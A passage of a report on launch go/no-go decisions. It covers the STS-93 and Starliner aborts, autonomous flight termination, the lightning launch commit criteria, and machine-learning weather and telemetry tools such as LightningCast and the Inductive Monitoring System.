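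A decision support tool could help by drawing the engineer's attention to the right reading, but it could also use up the time it saves. A model that needs ten seconds of data to recognise a fault would move the limit in the simple case from T-12 to T-22. If the tool displayed a probability that the engineer had to check against other sensors, the engineer would be doing the harder task in the second column. For faults that appear too late for the engineer to act, the team has to decide beforehand whether the sequencer should act on the tool's output.

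### STS-93 and the hydrogen reading

On 20 July 1999, five astronauts were aboard the Shuttle *Columbia* for mission STS-93, which was to carry the Chandra X-ray telescope into orbit. An instrument was sampling the compartment around the main engines for leaking hydrogen. According to the *STS-93 Space Shuttle Mission Report* (Fricke, 1999), the reading jumped at T-15 seconds from about 120 parts per million to 640, above the limit of 600.

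Starting the engines with hydrogen in the compartment could have made a leak more dangerous. Ozzie Fish, the engineer watching for hazardous gases, used the launch team's main voice channel to call for a stop. The sequencer operator, Barbara Kennedy, pressed the cutoff button less than half a second before the first engine start command, according to *STS-93 at Twenty Years* (Sloss, 2019).

The team at Kennedy had prepared for a manual cutoff, which needed one button to arm it and another to execute it. At T-31 seconds, the operator armed it with the left hand and then kept a thumb on the execute button. Even so, Sloss put the time for a manual stop at "a second or two". About eight seconds passed between the reading and the cutoff, compared with five in the invented budget for a single number and a single limit. If the same reading had arrived one second later and the team had reacted at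 the same speed, the engines would have begun to start.

The reading was false. Another sample at T-8 seconds showed the level back at about 120. Engineers later calculated that a real leak of that size would have taken roughly 70 seconds to clear, so the T-8 sample was strong evidence that there was no leak, but it came only about a second before the cutoff. A brief malfunction in the instrument's ion pump caused the false reading. This was a known problem with that type of equipment, although technicians had installed the pump less than two weeks earlier.

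NASA's *STS-93* gives the same reading but describes it as "more than double the allowable amount". Fricke's mission report gives a limit of 600, which the reading exceeded by only about 7%. The mission report is probably more reliable, because the offices responsible for the Shuttle's systems supplied its contents within two months of the flight. A reading only 7% over the limit makes an instrument error more plausible, but Fish did not have time to investigate that possibility.

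The cutoff was a false no-go, but calling for it was a reasonable decision because Fish had one reading, and it broke the rule. The cutoff came just before engine start, so *Columbia* was ready to try again two days later. If the team had waited for another sample and then shut the engines down on the pad after they had started, the same false alarm would have delayed the launch by weeks.

For the remaining attempts, managers required the team to confirm any similar jump on the main instrument before calling a hold, either with a second high sample from that instrument or with a matching level from the backup. This rule would have prevented the cutoff on 20 July, but the samples that night were seven seconds apart, so waiting for a second one would use up much of the remaining time. Even if the team could stop the count three seconds after the second sample, it would need the first by about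 T-17 to act before the engines started. The backup instrument could provide confirmation sooner, so it mattered most in the last seconds.

The sampling gap also affects the original time budget. If a real leak had begun just after one sample, the instrument might not have shown it for almost seven seconds, however fast the display, and the team would have needed another eight seconds to react.

Lightning prevented the second attempt on 22 July. The team held the countdown at T-5 minutes, but the storms stayed too close and it scrubbed the launch. *Columbia* took off on 23 July, three days after the false alarm, with a real hydrogen leak. About five seconds after the engines started, a pin came loose inside one of them, hit the nozzle and broke three cooling tubes, which leaked hydrogen at 3.7 pounds per second.

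This happened about two seconds before liftoff, too late for anyone to read a display and ask for a cutoff, and the automatic checks did not stop the launch. Engineers found the leak afterwards in engine data and photographs. The engines ran low on oxygen and shut down slightly early, leaving the Shuttle seven miles below its intended orbit, but the crew still deployed the telescope. A more serious fault at the same moment would have needed an automatic stop.

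### Starliner and the missing backup

On 1 June 2024, software automatically stopped the launch of Boeing's Starliner capsule with two astronauts aboard. The capsule was on an Atlas V rocket operated by United Launch Alliance (ULA). The launch sequencer took over at T-4 minutes and stopped the count ten seconds later, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Another Scrub for Starliner Crew Flight Test*.

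Heiney reported for NASA that the system had failed to verify the sequencer's "necessary redundancy", meaning it could not confirm that all the required backups were working. At a briefing that SpaceNews covered, ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, said that one of three ground computers had started up more slowly than the other two after the hold at T-4 minutes, and that the difference had triggered an automatic hold.

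Engineers then found a problem with a single power supply in one of three sets of ground equipment. Heiney reported that the power supply ran several computer cards, including one that controlled the valves for topping up the rocket's upper stage. NASA required all three sets for the last part of the countdown "to ensure crew safety", according to a statement quoted in TV20 Detroit's *NASA's Boeing Crew Flight Test prepares for next launch attempt*.

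The software stopped the count because the launch would have started with less protection against another failure, although none of these accounts describes a fault in the rocket. When one of three computers gives a wrong answer, the other two can outvote it, but if only two are working and they disagree, there is no majority. The launch might well have gone safely with two working computers, so this may have been a false no-go, but a successful launch would not have proved that the third was unnecessary.

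An engineer under pressure could easily have argued for going ahead with the two working computers. NASA and ULA had ruled this out before launch day, and the sequencer applied their rule in seconds. This is a good use of an automatic stop, because software can check the condition and people might be tempted to excuse it.

Nearly four minutes remained before the planned liftoff, but Starliner had an instantaneous launch window, so any hold meant a scrub. A longer window might not have saved the attempt, because the computers were close to the launch pad and technicians still had not been able to reach them when Bruno spoke a few hours later.

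### Ending a flight after liftoff

A rocket can still be dangerous after the countdown stops. If a launch aborts and nobody knows the rocket's status, the range assumes that the rocket could still take off without warning. Space Systems Command's instruction requires the flight termination system to stay ready until safety staff have checked that the rocket is no longer set up for launch.

After liftoff, a hold is no longer possible, and range safety can only let the flight continue or end it. With a ground-commanded system, the mission flight control officer watches a map showing the instantaneous impact point, which is where the rocket would come down if its thrust stopped at that moment. Engineers draw destruct lines on the map around the areas they need to protect, and the officer can end the flight if the impact point crosses one.

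The officer also has instructions for when a rocket flies erratically but has not crossed a line, and for when staff lose information about a rocket that could still endanger people. The officer must combine the written rules with the available data and "sound judgment". Range safety staff used this kind of system in October 2014, when a rocket carrying supplies to the International Space Station failed at NASA's Wallops site in Virginia. An officer sent the command before the rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily.

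An autonomous flight termination system moves the termination decision to a computer on the rocket. The computer calculates the rocket's position and speed, predicts where it would land, and compares the prediction with limits stored before launch. It ends the flight if the flight meets the conditions for termination.

People still have authority over the decision to end a flight, but they exercise it before launch. For government launches, the range commander approves the mission rules that the rocket's data files put into effect. The commander's unit must send these rules to the government mission director before the mission's formal readiness review. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* lists documents available to launch companies, including a schedule and test cases for checking the files. The government representative who monitors the system until liftoff has no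 part in the decision to end the flight.

The managers of STS-93 did something similar on a smaller scale when they decided what evidence would justify a hold on the next attempt, while they had time to examine the false reading. The engineer on duty only had to apply their decision but could still disagree with it, which an autonomous system does not allow.

An autonomous system changes what people need the display for, so the range's standards allow a longer delay. If an officer has to send the destruct command, a delay of less than 250 milliseconds between receiving the data and displaying it is generally acceptable. For a rocket with an autonomous system, the delay can usually be up to five seconds. The display is then meant to help people detect an abnormal flight, find the debris and notify the emergency services, and a new measurement every 2.5 seconds is normally enough for that.

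A rocket's predicted impact point keeps moving during any delay in responding, so a slower response requires a destruct line further from populated areas. Suppose, as an invented example, that the point moves at two kilometres per second. It would move 500 metres during a quarter-second display delay, and another four kilometres if the officer then took two seconds to react. If an onboard computer responded in a tenth of a second, the point would move only 200 metres. The officer's destruct line would therefore have to be 4.3 kilometres further from a town than the computer's line to give the same protection.

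Space Systems Command requires enough room between the planned path and protected areas for a normal rocket to stay within the destruct limits. Moving the destruct line to allow for a slower response can therefore rule out flight paths that would otherwise be acceptable, or increase the chance of destroying a rocket that would have returned to its course.

### Autonomous termination at US ranges in 2026

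SpaceX first launched a Falcon 9 with an autonomous system on 19 February 2017. General Jay Raymond, who then led Air Force Space Command, expected the change to save time and money because launches would need fewer radars and less telemetry, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In a November 2019 memorandum, he set a target of making all launches autonomous by the start of fiscal year 2026. The Vandenberg portal lists the deadline as 1 October 2025 for space launches from both the Eastern and Western Ranges.

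Some rockets still rely on a human command to terminate a flight. The Space Launch System, which carried Artemis II in April 2026, has no autonomous termination system. All new rockets are required to have one as of 2025, but NASA's rocket was not designed with one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Space Force Is Supporting NASA’s Artemis II Mission*. The range planned for about 28 people at its consoles for Artemis II, compared with four or five for a typical launch.

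Under the 2019 policy quoted by Defense Daily, the ranges will support ground-commanded destruction for existing test programmes for longer, until 1 October 2030. Programmes that still need it after that date will have to provide an acceptable system themselves. In 2026, autonomous termination is the standard for new space rockets at these ranges, while human officers still handle termination for some older vehicles and tests.

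### Should a person keep the destruct command?

Besides being faster, an autonomous termination system does not need a command link from the ground, though its own computers and sensors can fail. A ground-commanded system needs working tracking equipment, displays and radio links as well as an alert officer. Space Systems Command requires the ground tracking system to be 99.9% reliable, so even equipment that meets the standard could fail. On Artemis II, the problem with the termination system was in hardware that would have carried the command from the ground, and it could have prevented the launch even if the rocket itself was working.

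Staffing matters more as launches become more frequent. Lieutenant Colonel Gregory Allen, whose squadron operates the Eastern Range, told Defense One (2026) that without an autonomous system, "you have to call up multiple range assets". The Eastern Range supported more than 100 launches in 2025, according to Space Systems Command. For every 100 launches, the range would have to fill 2,800 console places with 28 people per launch, or 500 with five. The Space Force credited SpaceX's autonomous system with making three launches possible within 11 days in 2021, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force*.

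The main argument for keeping an officer is that the rules might not cover every situation. A person may recognise that a strange display comes from bad tracking data, or see that a rocket is out of control before it reaches a line. A mistake in the rules could also affect every rocket that uses them, rather than the single flight affected by an officer's mistake.

Automatic countdown stops are weak evidence for automating the destruction of a rocket in flight, because the errors have different consequences. If a sequencer stops a good launch on the ground, the team can usually try again. If a termination system wrongly ends a good flight, it destroys the rocket and probably its cargo. If it fails to end a bad flight, people on the ground may die. Designers therefore can't make a termination system safe simply by having it end the flight whenever the data are unclear, as they often can by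 stopping a countdown.

An officer can help with unusual cases only if there is time to understand them. When the impact point is seconds from a populated area, an officer who pauses to question the data may destroy the rocket too late to protect anyone. The case for automation is therefore strongest close to land and for rockets whose failures engineers understand well. It is weaker for a new rocket, which may behave in ways nobody has modelled, although the ranges now require an autonomous system for new rockets too.

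It can also be hard to find out afterwards why the software acted. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* discusses this problem in military systems and satellite services, where software can allocate resources in milliseconds under rules that people wrote months earlier. The article supports using automation at that speed, but argues that ordinary logs often omit the factors used in a decision. It proposes recording the data and confidence levels behind each decision, the options and their scores, and the model version.

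Flight termination already meets part of this standard. Space Systems Command requires the company to record and analyse data from the autonomous system, from the launch-day tests until the system switches off. The system follows fixed rules, so investigators can compare the recorded flight with those rules and identify the condition that triggered destruction. A learned model would make this harder, because investigators could run the same data through it and get the same answer without learning why. The Space Review warns that an explanation generated afterwards by a second model may be plausible without being true. Range commanders can currently read the rules they approve, but if they approved a learned model, they would be accepting behaviour known mainly from tests.

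## What the weather and telemetry tools compute

The software that most directly affects a go/no-go decision either analyzes the weather or monitors telemetry, the stream of measurements from the rocket and its ground equipment. This section starts with lightning because the rules about it are public and several teams have built machine-learning models to predict it.

### How a rocket triggers lightning

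As a rocket and its conductive exhaust trail climb through an electric field, they compress the field around them until the air breaks down and current flows. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, say this strengthens the field more than a hundredfold, so a rocket may be in danger from a field only a hundredth as strong as natural lightning needs. The field under a clear sky, a few hundred volts per metre, is too weak to cause a strike.

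In 1969, NASA discovered that clouds that produce no lightning of their own could still endanger a rocket. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during launch and the spacecraft temporarily lost power, but backup systems saved the mission. Until then, the only lightning rule had been to avoid flying through thunderstorm clouds. NASA then wrote rules for these other clouds.

Despite those rules, Atlas-Centaur 67 was lost to lightning on 26 March 1987. The rocket was carrying a Navy communications satellite when it triggered a flash to the ground about 48 seconds after liftoff. *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident* traces the loss to a surge that the lightning current produced in the wiring of the upper stage's computer. The computer issued a wrong steering command, the rocket turned sideways, and the force of the air began to break it up. Range safety then sent the destruct command so that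 the debris would fall in a permitted area.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, Busse, the NASA official leading the investigation, said that one rule banned liftoff with lightning within five miles of the pad. Instruments had recorded a strike 16 minutes before launch, but it was 17.8 miles away, so the launch team seemed at first to have followed its rules. The formal inquiry, however, found "no convincing evidence" that the launch crew had met the criterion on avoiding electrical hazards, according to *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*.

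These findings are compatible, because a team can satisfy a rule about the distance to lightning without knowing whether the cloud overhead is charged. The Cape already had instruments that could measure the charge. *A Field-Mill Proxy Climatology for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Gardner, White and colleagues, 2024) reports that a weather officer noticed a reading of about 3,000 volts per metre after the launch. The team could have avoided this false go without a better forecast if somebody had looked at the existing measurement and had a clear duty to act on it. The investigators recommended clarifying the duties of weather officers and launch directors.

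### The lightning criteria

A panel of experts on atmospheric electricity rewrote the rules in 1988. NASA (2023) publishes the current version as a technical standard, NASA-STD-4010A, and the Space Force and the FAA refer to it in their own rules. It has ten groups of criteria. Many of them use temperature, because charge builds up mainly where ice and liquid water mix, and a cloud whose top is very cold has probably grown tall enough for this to happen. The rule for cumulus clouds, the heaped kind that can grow into thunderstorms, becomes stricter as the rocket's path gets closer:

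| Distance from the flight path to the cloud | No launch if the cloud top is at or below |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 nautical miles | −20 °C |
| Up to 5 nautical miles | −10 °C |
| The rocket would fly through the cloud | −5 °C, or +5 °C unless the cloud meets extra conditions |

Another rule forbids flight through a cloud layer at least 4,500 feet thick if any part of the layer is between 0 and −20 °C, with exceptions for some harmless layers. Several rules cover anvil clouds, the flat sheets that spread from the tops of thunderstorms and can carry charge a long way. *Nowcasting Thunderstorm Anvil Clouds Over KSC/CCAFS* describes electrified anvils over the Cape that came from storms more than 200 kilometres away.

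The rule closest to the Atlas-Centaur accident concerns the electric field at the ground. A network of 31 field mills measures it around the Cape. Each mill has a spinning rotor and takes 50 readings a second, and the weather team receives one-minute averages. If *E* is the field at a mill, the basic condition is

|*E*| < 1,000 volts per metre

at every mill within five nautical miles of the flight path for the last 15 minutes. Between 1,000 and 1,500, the team may still launch if there are no opaque clouds within ten nautical miles, or if all of them are too warm to hold a dangerous charge. At 1,500 or above, the team can launch only if the sky is free of opaque clouds and a single mill is responsible, with at least two working mills within three nautical miles of it and every mill in that area reading below 1,000.

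Experiments have led to both looser and tighter limits. For years, forecasters at the Cape saw electric fields rise just after sunrise in clear summer weather, usually at one field mill at a time. In 1996 this "sunrise effect" threatened to scrub a Shuttle launch, so NASA paid for balloon flights, which showed that the field was too shallow to be dangerous. The rules then allowed for it. In a later aircraft campaign, researchers found hazardous fields in parts of clouds whose radar echoes were too faint to count as cloud under the old definition, and in 2003 the range tightened the limits by changing the definition.

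The criteria require the people who want to launch to have "clear and convincing evidence" that no criterion is violated at the time of launch. If it is unclear which of several criteria covers a cloud, they must apply them all. They may not switch off an instrument to clear a violation.

According to NASA, no rocket launched in the United States has triggered or encountered lightning since Atlas-Centaur 67 and the start of strict adherence to these rules. This is good evidence that the rules work, but it doesn't show how many of the launches they stopped would have been safe. An older study that Roeder and McNamara cite found that the lightning rules had scrubbed nearly 5% of launches from the Cape and delayed 35%. A tool that reduced those numbers without allowing dangerous launches would be valuable.

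Thacker's *45th WS enhances launch weather ops* describes a program that the 45th Weather Squadron, which forecasts for launches at the Cape, was developing with another unit. It would use radar, lightning detections and the rocket's trajectory to check the criteria automatically in three dimensions, and alert the launch weather officer to a violation. The squadron intended it to complement the officer's final evaluation. A program like this applies fixed rules to current measurements, so it is easier to verify than the learned models described next, but it can't forecast the weather half an hour ahead.

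### LightningCast

LightningCast, the AI model that showed a nearly 60% chance of lightning within the hour at the first Artemis I attempt, forecasts lightning from satellite images. It uses four bands of visible and infrared light, which carry information about how thick and cold the clouds are and whether their tops contain ice or liquid water. From a single set of images, it calculates the probability of lightning at each point on a two-kilometre grid.

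Cintineo, Pavolonis and Sieglaff (2022), in *ProbSevere LightningCast*, explain how they built it. They took satellite images from 2019 and labelled each point 1 if a lightning detector on the same satellite saw a flash there within the next hour, and 0 if it didn't. They then trained a neural network that first shrinks the image to find broad patterns and then expands it again to assign a probability to each point. If *p* is the model's probability of lightning, the training penalty for that point is

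−ln *p* if lightning followed, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not.

A 90% forecast before a lightning flash receives a penalty of 0.1, while a 10% forecast receives 2.3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty, which discourages confident mistakes.

Cintineo and colleagues tested LightningCast on images from 2020. When they counted any probability of 35% or more as a prediction of lightning, the model predicted 60–80% of lightning in most places, and 30–50% of its predictions were false alarms. They scored the model by dividing its correct predictions of lightning by the total of those correct predictions, misses and false alarms. A perfect model would score 1, and LightningCast scored about 0.4 at its best threshold. Overall accuracy would be misleading because lightning followed at only 1.6% of the points in the test, so a program that always predicted "no lightning" would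 be right 98.4% of the time.

When the model correctly predicted new lightning at a location, half of the warnings came at least 17.5 minutes before the first flash, and a quarter came at least 32.5 minutes before. That could be enough time to get workers off a launch pad or to warn a launch team that a gap between storms is closing. But the model's probabilities were too high across the whole range, so lightning followed a 60% forecast less than 60% of the time. A forecaster who took the Artemis I figure literally would probably have overestimated the risk.

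CIMSS's *LightningCast Quick Guide* (2024) lists several other weaknesses. The model has trouble with storms developing beneath a thick anvil, because the satellite sees only the cloud on top. The tall, cold clouds of tropical cyclones can cause false alarms, and the model predicts too much lightning from November to February. Cintineo and colleagues suspected that the winter problem arose because they kept only examples in which lightning covered at least 2.5% of the image, and relatively few of those came from the winter months.

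A second version adds radar, which can detect ice inside a cloud. In tests described in *The Impact of Radar Reflectivity Data in a Satellite-based Lightning Nowcasting Model* (2026), the combined model gave an average of 20–30 minutes' warning of a first flash at its most skilful thresholds. The satellite images added roughly 5–10 minutes compared with radar alone. On 29 April 2026, when thick cloud covered the Dallas–Fort Worth area, the new version gave 17 minutes more warning than the old one in one place and five minutes more in another, according to CIMSS's *LightningCast v1 vs v2* (2026). The developers picked that day as an illustration, so the average results are better evidence.

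As of May 2026, the first version of LightningCast was moving into NOAA's regular operations and forecasters were evaluating the second at a NOAA test facility. People had been using the model for real decisions long before then, while it was still experimental, and NOAA (2025) listed rocket launches among the events for which forecasters consulted it. This shows that LightningCast is used around launches, but not that a launch weather officer relies on it to judge the criteria.

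### LaunchCast and the daily lightning forecast

LightningCast's developers trained it on images of the contiguous United States, Mexico and the nearby ocean. LaunchCast is a research model for the area around Kennedy Space Center, where a dense network of instruments could in principle improve predictions.

In *LaunchCast*, McClung and McGovern (2024) originally planned to feed their model simple measurements from ten weather towers near the coast. They were inspired partly by another study's model, which used readings such as pressure, temperature and humidity to predict lightning 10 to 30 minutes ahead. They intended to train their model on data from 2017 to 2021 and test it on data from 2022, taking the correct answers from the Cape's own lightning detectors.

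The published results are for a different design, so they don't show whether the ten towers would have been enough. McClung's doctoral thesis, *Lightning Prediction with Deep Learning at Varying Temporal and Spatial Scales* (2026), gave LaunchCast five variables from a weather forecasting model, along with radar-based observations, satellite lightning detections and field mill readings. LaunchCast predicts lightning in 15-minute steps up to an hour ahead, and its score fell from 0.47 at the start of the hour to 0.26 at the end.

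The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of lightning predictions that are right, and recall is the share of lightning that the model predicts. Lowering the alert threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the same as the frequency of lightning in the test. A score of 0.26 would therefore be much better than guessing if lightning occurred in 2% of cases, but no better if it occurred in 26%.

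For the same reason, LaunchCast's score isn't comparable with LightningCast's, or even with that of BoltCast, another model in McClung's thesis. BoltCast covers the whole contiguous United States and scored 0.52 for lightning four days ahead, twice what LaunchCast scored for the end of the next hour. But LaunchCast has to predict the right place and quarter of an hour, so BoltCast's higher score doesn't mean that lightning at the Cape is easier to predict with more notice.

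McClung found that the average field-mill readings influenced LaunchCast's predictions within five nautical miles of the site, the same distance used in the launch rules' surface field criterion. This match suggests that the model learned something physically sensible, though it doesn't make the predictions accurate.

Another research team looked at the daily lightning forecast, which the weather squadron produced by hand. Saul, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Atmospheric Meteorological Effects on Forecasting Daily Lightning Occurrence at Cape Canaveral*, used 34 measurements from each of 334 weather balloon flights between 2012 and 2021. Their best neural network had an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number:

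F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Without 13 of the wind-related measurements, the score dropped to 0.66. The dataset is small for a neural network. The forecast covers the whole day, so it is mostly useful for planning work on the pad and can't help a launch team choose between 6:20 and 6:50 in the evening. NASA has also applied for a patent on its own lightning predictor, *Lightning-AI*, and lists delaying launch windows as one possible use.

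### Atmo's forecasts for the Cape

Atmo, a San Francisco company, makes general weather forecasts. The 45th Weather Squadron began working with it in 2023, according to Pultarova's *Google-inspired AI model improves Cape Canaveral space launch weather forecasts by 50%*. Atmo trained its model on 45 years of weather data, using the same kind of technology that underlies language models. The squadron's meteorologists use the forecasts to plan for launches.

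Conventional forecasting programs use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will move, which takes a supercomputer three to nine hours, according to Johan Mathe, Atmo's chief technology officer. Atmo's model learned patterns from past weather and can produce a forecast in about ten seconds on one machine, so it can run again every few minutes as new measurements arrive. This is an advantage at the Cape, where a storm can form while a slow forecast is still running. The company also says the model can distinguish conditions within an area of less than a square kilometre.

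The 50% in Pultarova's headline is Atmo's figure. Mathe claimed only "up to" 50% better predictions for measures including wind, temperature and humidity, so the error in a wind forecast might fall from four knots to two in the best case and hardly change in others. Pultarova's article doesn't describe the test or the forecasts that Atmo used for comparison.

Lightning isn't among the three measures the article names. Better wind and humidity forecasts might improve lightning forecasts indirectly, since wind measurements helped Saul and colleagues' model, but somebody would have to test this. The figure doesn't mean that the Cape will scrub half as many launches, because a perfect forecast of a thunderstorm at liftoff still leads to a scrub, although it could save the team from filling the tanks first.

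### Why a low probability isn't a "go"

Suppose lightning strikes eight nautical miles from the flight path at 6:00 p.m. By 6:20 the storm is dying, and a model correctly estimates only a 3% chance of more lightning in the next hour. Unless the cloud and field-mill conditions for an exception are met, the team still has to wait until 6:30, because the criterion is based on lightning in the previous 30 minutes, not on forecasts.

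Conversely, a model might give a 60% chance of lightning within an hour while every criterion is satisfied, and the rules would allow a launch. Most of that risk might come after the rocket has left. The weather officer would still have good reason to watch the clouds closely, because a growing cumulus cloud could break a temperature rule long before it produced lightning.

A more basic problem is that the lightning models and the rules deal with different events. Cintineo and colleagues trained LightningCast to predict flashes that a satellite could see. The training data labeled a highly charged cloud that never produced a flash as "no lightning", but such a cloud could still destroy a rocket. Training the model better on the same labels would make it give these clouds even lower probabilities.

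Florida has the most thunderstorms in the country and the Californian coast has some of the fewest, but the lightning criteria used to scrub launches at similar rates in both places. Roeder and McNamara report that before the rules changed in 1998, the criteria scrubbed 5.4% of launches at Vandenberg in California and 4.7% at Cape Canaveral in Florida, the two main American launch ranges. A model that perfectly predicted natural lightning would have shown a low risk on most days in California, including many when the criteria kept rockets on the ground, rightly or wrongly.

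The same limit applies to the weather squadron's own forecasts. According to FOX Weather's *Forecasting for a rocket launch begins months before liftoff*, the squadron starts issuing its "probability of violation" about five days before a planned launch. This forecast does predict the relevant event, a broken rule. A 10% chance of violation is a reason to start the countdown, but by the end of the countdown the officer needs to know whether a rule is actually being broken, which only current measurements can show.

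A learned model could still become part of the criteria through a provision in NASA's standard that permits an alternative rule if the launch company clearly and convincingly demonstrates that it is at least as safe. The anvil cloud rule is a precedent. In 2000 and 2001, scientists flew an aircraft with field mills through clouds, compared the electric fields with radar data, and developed a radar measure that could identify harmless anvils. The range adopted the measure in 2005, after about four years of analysis, and expected an average of 30% more opportunities to launch when anvils were present. A model that estimated the present electric field inside a cloud could be adopted the same way, but it would need measurements from inside clouds to learn from and a much more demanding test than predicting the next flash.

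### From fixed limits to normal behaviour

A launch team checks the rocket much as it checks the weather, by comparing measurements with limits. This works well for individual readings but poorly for combinations of them. For example, a hypothetical pump might be allowed to run at 1,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute with an outlet pressure of 20 to 60 bar. In every normal test, the pressure has been low when the pump was slow and high when it was fast. If the pump now runs at 2,900 revolutions per minute but produces only 25 bar, both readings are within limits, but the combination is alarming because a fast pump that hardly raises the pressure may not be moving much fluid.

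Engineers could write a rule for this pump, but a rocket has thousands of measurements and far more combinations. In the early 2000s, David Iverson at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a program, the Inductive Monitoring System, that learns the normal combinations from past data. It sorts normal readings into groups and records the lowest and highest value of each measurement in each group. When a new set of readings arrives, the program finds the nearest group and calculates how far the readings fall outside that group's ranges.

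In a simplified version, the score is

*d* = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²),

where *e*ᵢ is the distance of measurement *i* outside the group's range, divided by the full width of its safe limits. Suppose one group contains the slow runs, at 1,000 to 1,500 revolutions and 20 to 30 bar, and another contains the fast runs, at 2,500 to 3,000 revolutions and 50 to 60 bar. The suspicious reading is closest to the fast group. Its speed fits, so *e*₁ is 0, but its pressure is 25 bar too low out of a safe range of 40, so *e*₂ is about 0.63. The score is therefore about 0.63, whereas a reading inside either group would score 0.

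The program can be trained without examples of faults, which makes it especially attractive for rockets, but it can't identify which fault has occurred. An engineer can see from a high score that the readings are unlike the training data, and can see which measurements contribute most, but has to work out the cause.

NASA tried to fill that gap with the Ground Diagnostic Prototype for Ares I-X, a test rocket that flew in October 2009. The prototype combined Iverson's program with two others. One used a model of how faults spread through the equipment to work out which component could explain a set of symptoms, and the other applied rules written by experts. Together they monitored the hydraulic system that swivelled the first stage's nozzle and the ground equipment that supported it. The prototype was a demonstration, and the launch team didn't depend on it to decide whether to fly. The project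 could show that the software worked with a real rocket's data, but because Ares I-X flew only once, it couldn't measure how often the software would miss a serious fault.

### Predicting when a reading will cross its limit

The launch-support platform at The Aerospace Corporation predicts whether a reading is heading for an unacceptable value, whereas a fixed limit gives no warning until the reading crosses it.

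The benefit of a forecast depends on how steadily the reading changes. In a hypothetical case, a temperature of 80 degrees is rising by half a degree a minute towards a limit of 90. A straight-line forecast predicts that it will reach the limit in 20 minutes. If noise in the data leaves the true rate anywhere between a quarter of a degree and one degree a minute, the team might have anywhere from 10 to 40 minutes. The forecast is a useful reason to start investigating, but like a lightning forecast, it doesn't show that the vehicle has broken a criterion. A forecast of safe temperatures also doesn't prove that the sensor is working.

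Engineers can also set up alerts in plain language. Lillian Shido, who directs the systems for the company's operations centre, gave the example of asking the platform to "notify me when this exceeds the limits defined by XYZ". Engineers previously needed to know a programming language or formula syntax to do this. The company was also exploring language models for reading documents and was developing tools to scan thousands of component test reports for problems.

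Of the telemetry tools described here, this platform is the closest to everyday use in launch support. Its published description explains what engineers can do with the software but gives no figures for missed crossings, false alerts or misunderstood requests, so readers can't judge how far engineers should trust it. By contrast, the research model that learned 101 fault settings was tested on known faults, but only in simulation.

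### How the models fail

Weather models have far more training data than models of rocket faults do. Cintineo and colleagues trained LightningCast on about 76,000 image sections that each contained lightning. A launch company may have data on only a handful of real failures for a given engine, each with a different cause. Even a perfect record on so few cases proves little, because a tool that detected all ten real faults in a test could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. But triggered lightning is as rare as engine failure. Roeder and McNamara list only Apollo 12, Atlas-Centaur 67 and a possible third strike, on an Atlas in 1976, so nobody could train a model directly on examples of it.

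Engineers can avoid the shortage by training a model on normal behaviour, as Iverson did, but the model then depends on normal behaviour staying the same. If a company upgrades an engine to run at a higher pressure, every healthy run of the new engine may look abnormal. The team could widen the model's ranges until the alerts stop, but the wider ranges might accept a reading that would be a clear warning sign on either version. Data from a few flights or ground tests of the new version would help, but there is least of it just after the upgrade, when a design fault is most likely to appear.

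When LightningCast's developers applied a slightly simpler version to a second satellite, which looks mainly at the Pacific, it did well near Hawaii and the western United States. But in much of the tropical storm belt and the northern Pacific, at least 80% of its lightning predictions were false alarms. Ocean storms tend to have weaker updraughts and produce less lightning than storms over land that look similar from above. The software was working as designed, and a user could not have told from a single forecast that it was operating in conditions unlike those it was developed for.

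Broken sensors cause trouble for both fixed rules and learned models. When Gardner and colleagues examined 18 years of field-mill data, they found readings that jumged above 12,000 volts per metre and stayed there, sometimes for an hour or longer. After consulting the weather squadron, they deleted the doubtful readings, which made up 0.004% of about 312 million, or roughly 12,000 minutes of false values. During a countdown, a single stuck mill near the flight path could block a launch for an hour. A weather officer would have to judge the jump as it happened, without the full record the researchers had.

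The field-mill criterion uses neighbouring instruments, so one extreme reading under a clear sky doesn't necessarily stop the launch. A learned model can do the same if its designers give it several independent measurements of the same thing. A sensor that sticks at a normal value is much harder to catch. The score stays low and the display stays green while the real temperature or pressure climbs, which can lead to a false go.

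Losing a sensor completely can be easier to handle if the developers have prepared for it. A faulty cooling system on that second satellite made one of LightningCast's four inputs unusable for parts of the year. The team trained the simpler version to work without that input, and the best score on the original satellite's data dropped by only 0.011. A model without such a fallback might have kept producing probabilities from corrupted images.

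A language model's errors are harder to spot on a screen because a wrong answer can be as clear and confident as a right one. A launch company might ask an assistant how long to wait after lightning in a detached anvil, an anvil cloud that has separated from its storm. If the anvil is more than three and up to ten nautical miles from the flight path, the basic wait is 30 minutes. If it is closer but the rocket would not fly through it, the team must wait another two and a half hours unless the cloud meets certain radar, temperature or electric field conditions. An assistant that answered "30 minutes" for the closer cloud would be quoting a real rule from the right section of the standard, but the team could end up sending a rocket past a charged cloud.

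The assistant could also retrieve the right paragraph from the wrong edition. NASA changed the detached anvil rule when it replaced the 2017 standard in 2023, along with the rules on surface electric fields, debris clouds, thick cloud layers and smoke. Both editions are official and almost identically worded, so an engineer would be unlikely to spot the mistake from the answer alone. The assistant should therefore display the full paragraph, its exceptions and the edition next to the answer. Alerts that engineers request in plain language need a similar check. If the software attaches a request to the wrong sensor, the engineer will receive no alert and may assume nothing is wrong, so the screen should show which measurement and limit the software is monitoring.

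## Setting alert thresholds and displaying the tool's advice

If a model estimates a 2% chance of a serious fault, the launch team still has to decide whether 2% is enough to stop. Someone must choose the probability at which the tool raises an alert, and someone must design what the engineer sees when it does. Meteorologists have worked on setting such thresholds for a century. Much of the evidence on displaying alerts comes from pilots, drivers and people searching medical images.

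### The cost-loss rule

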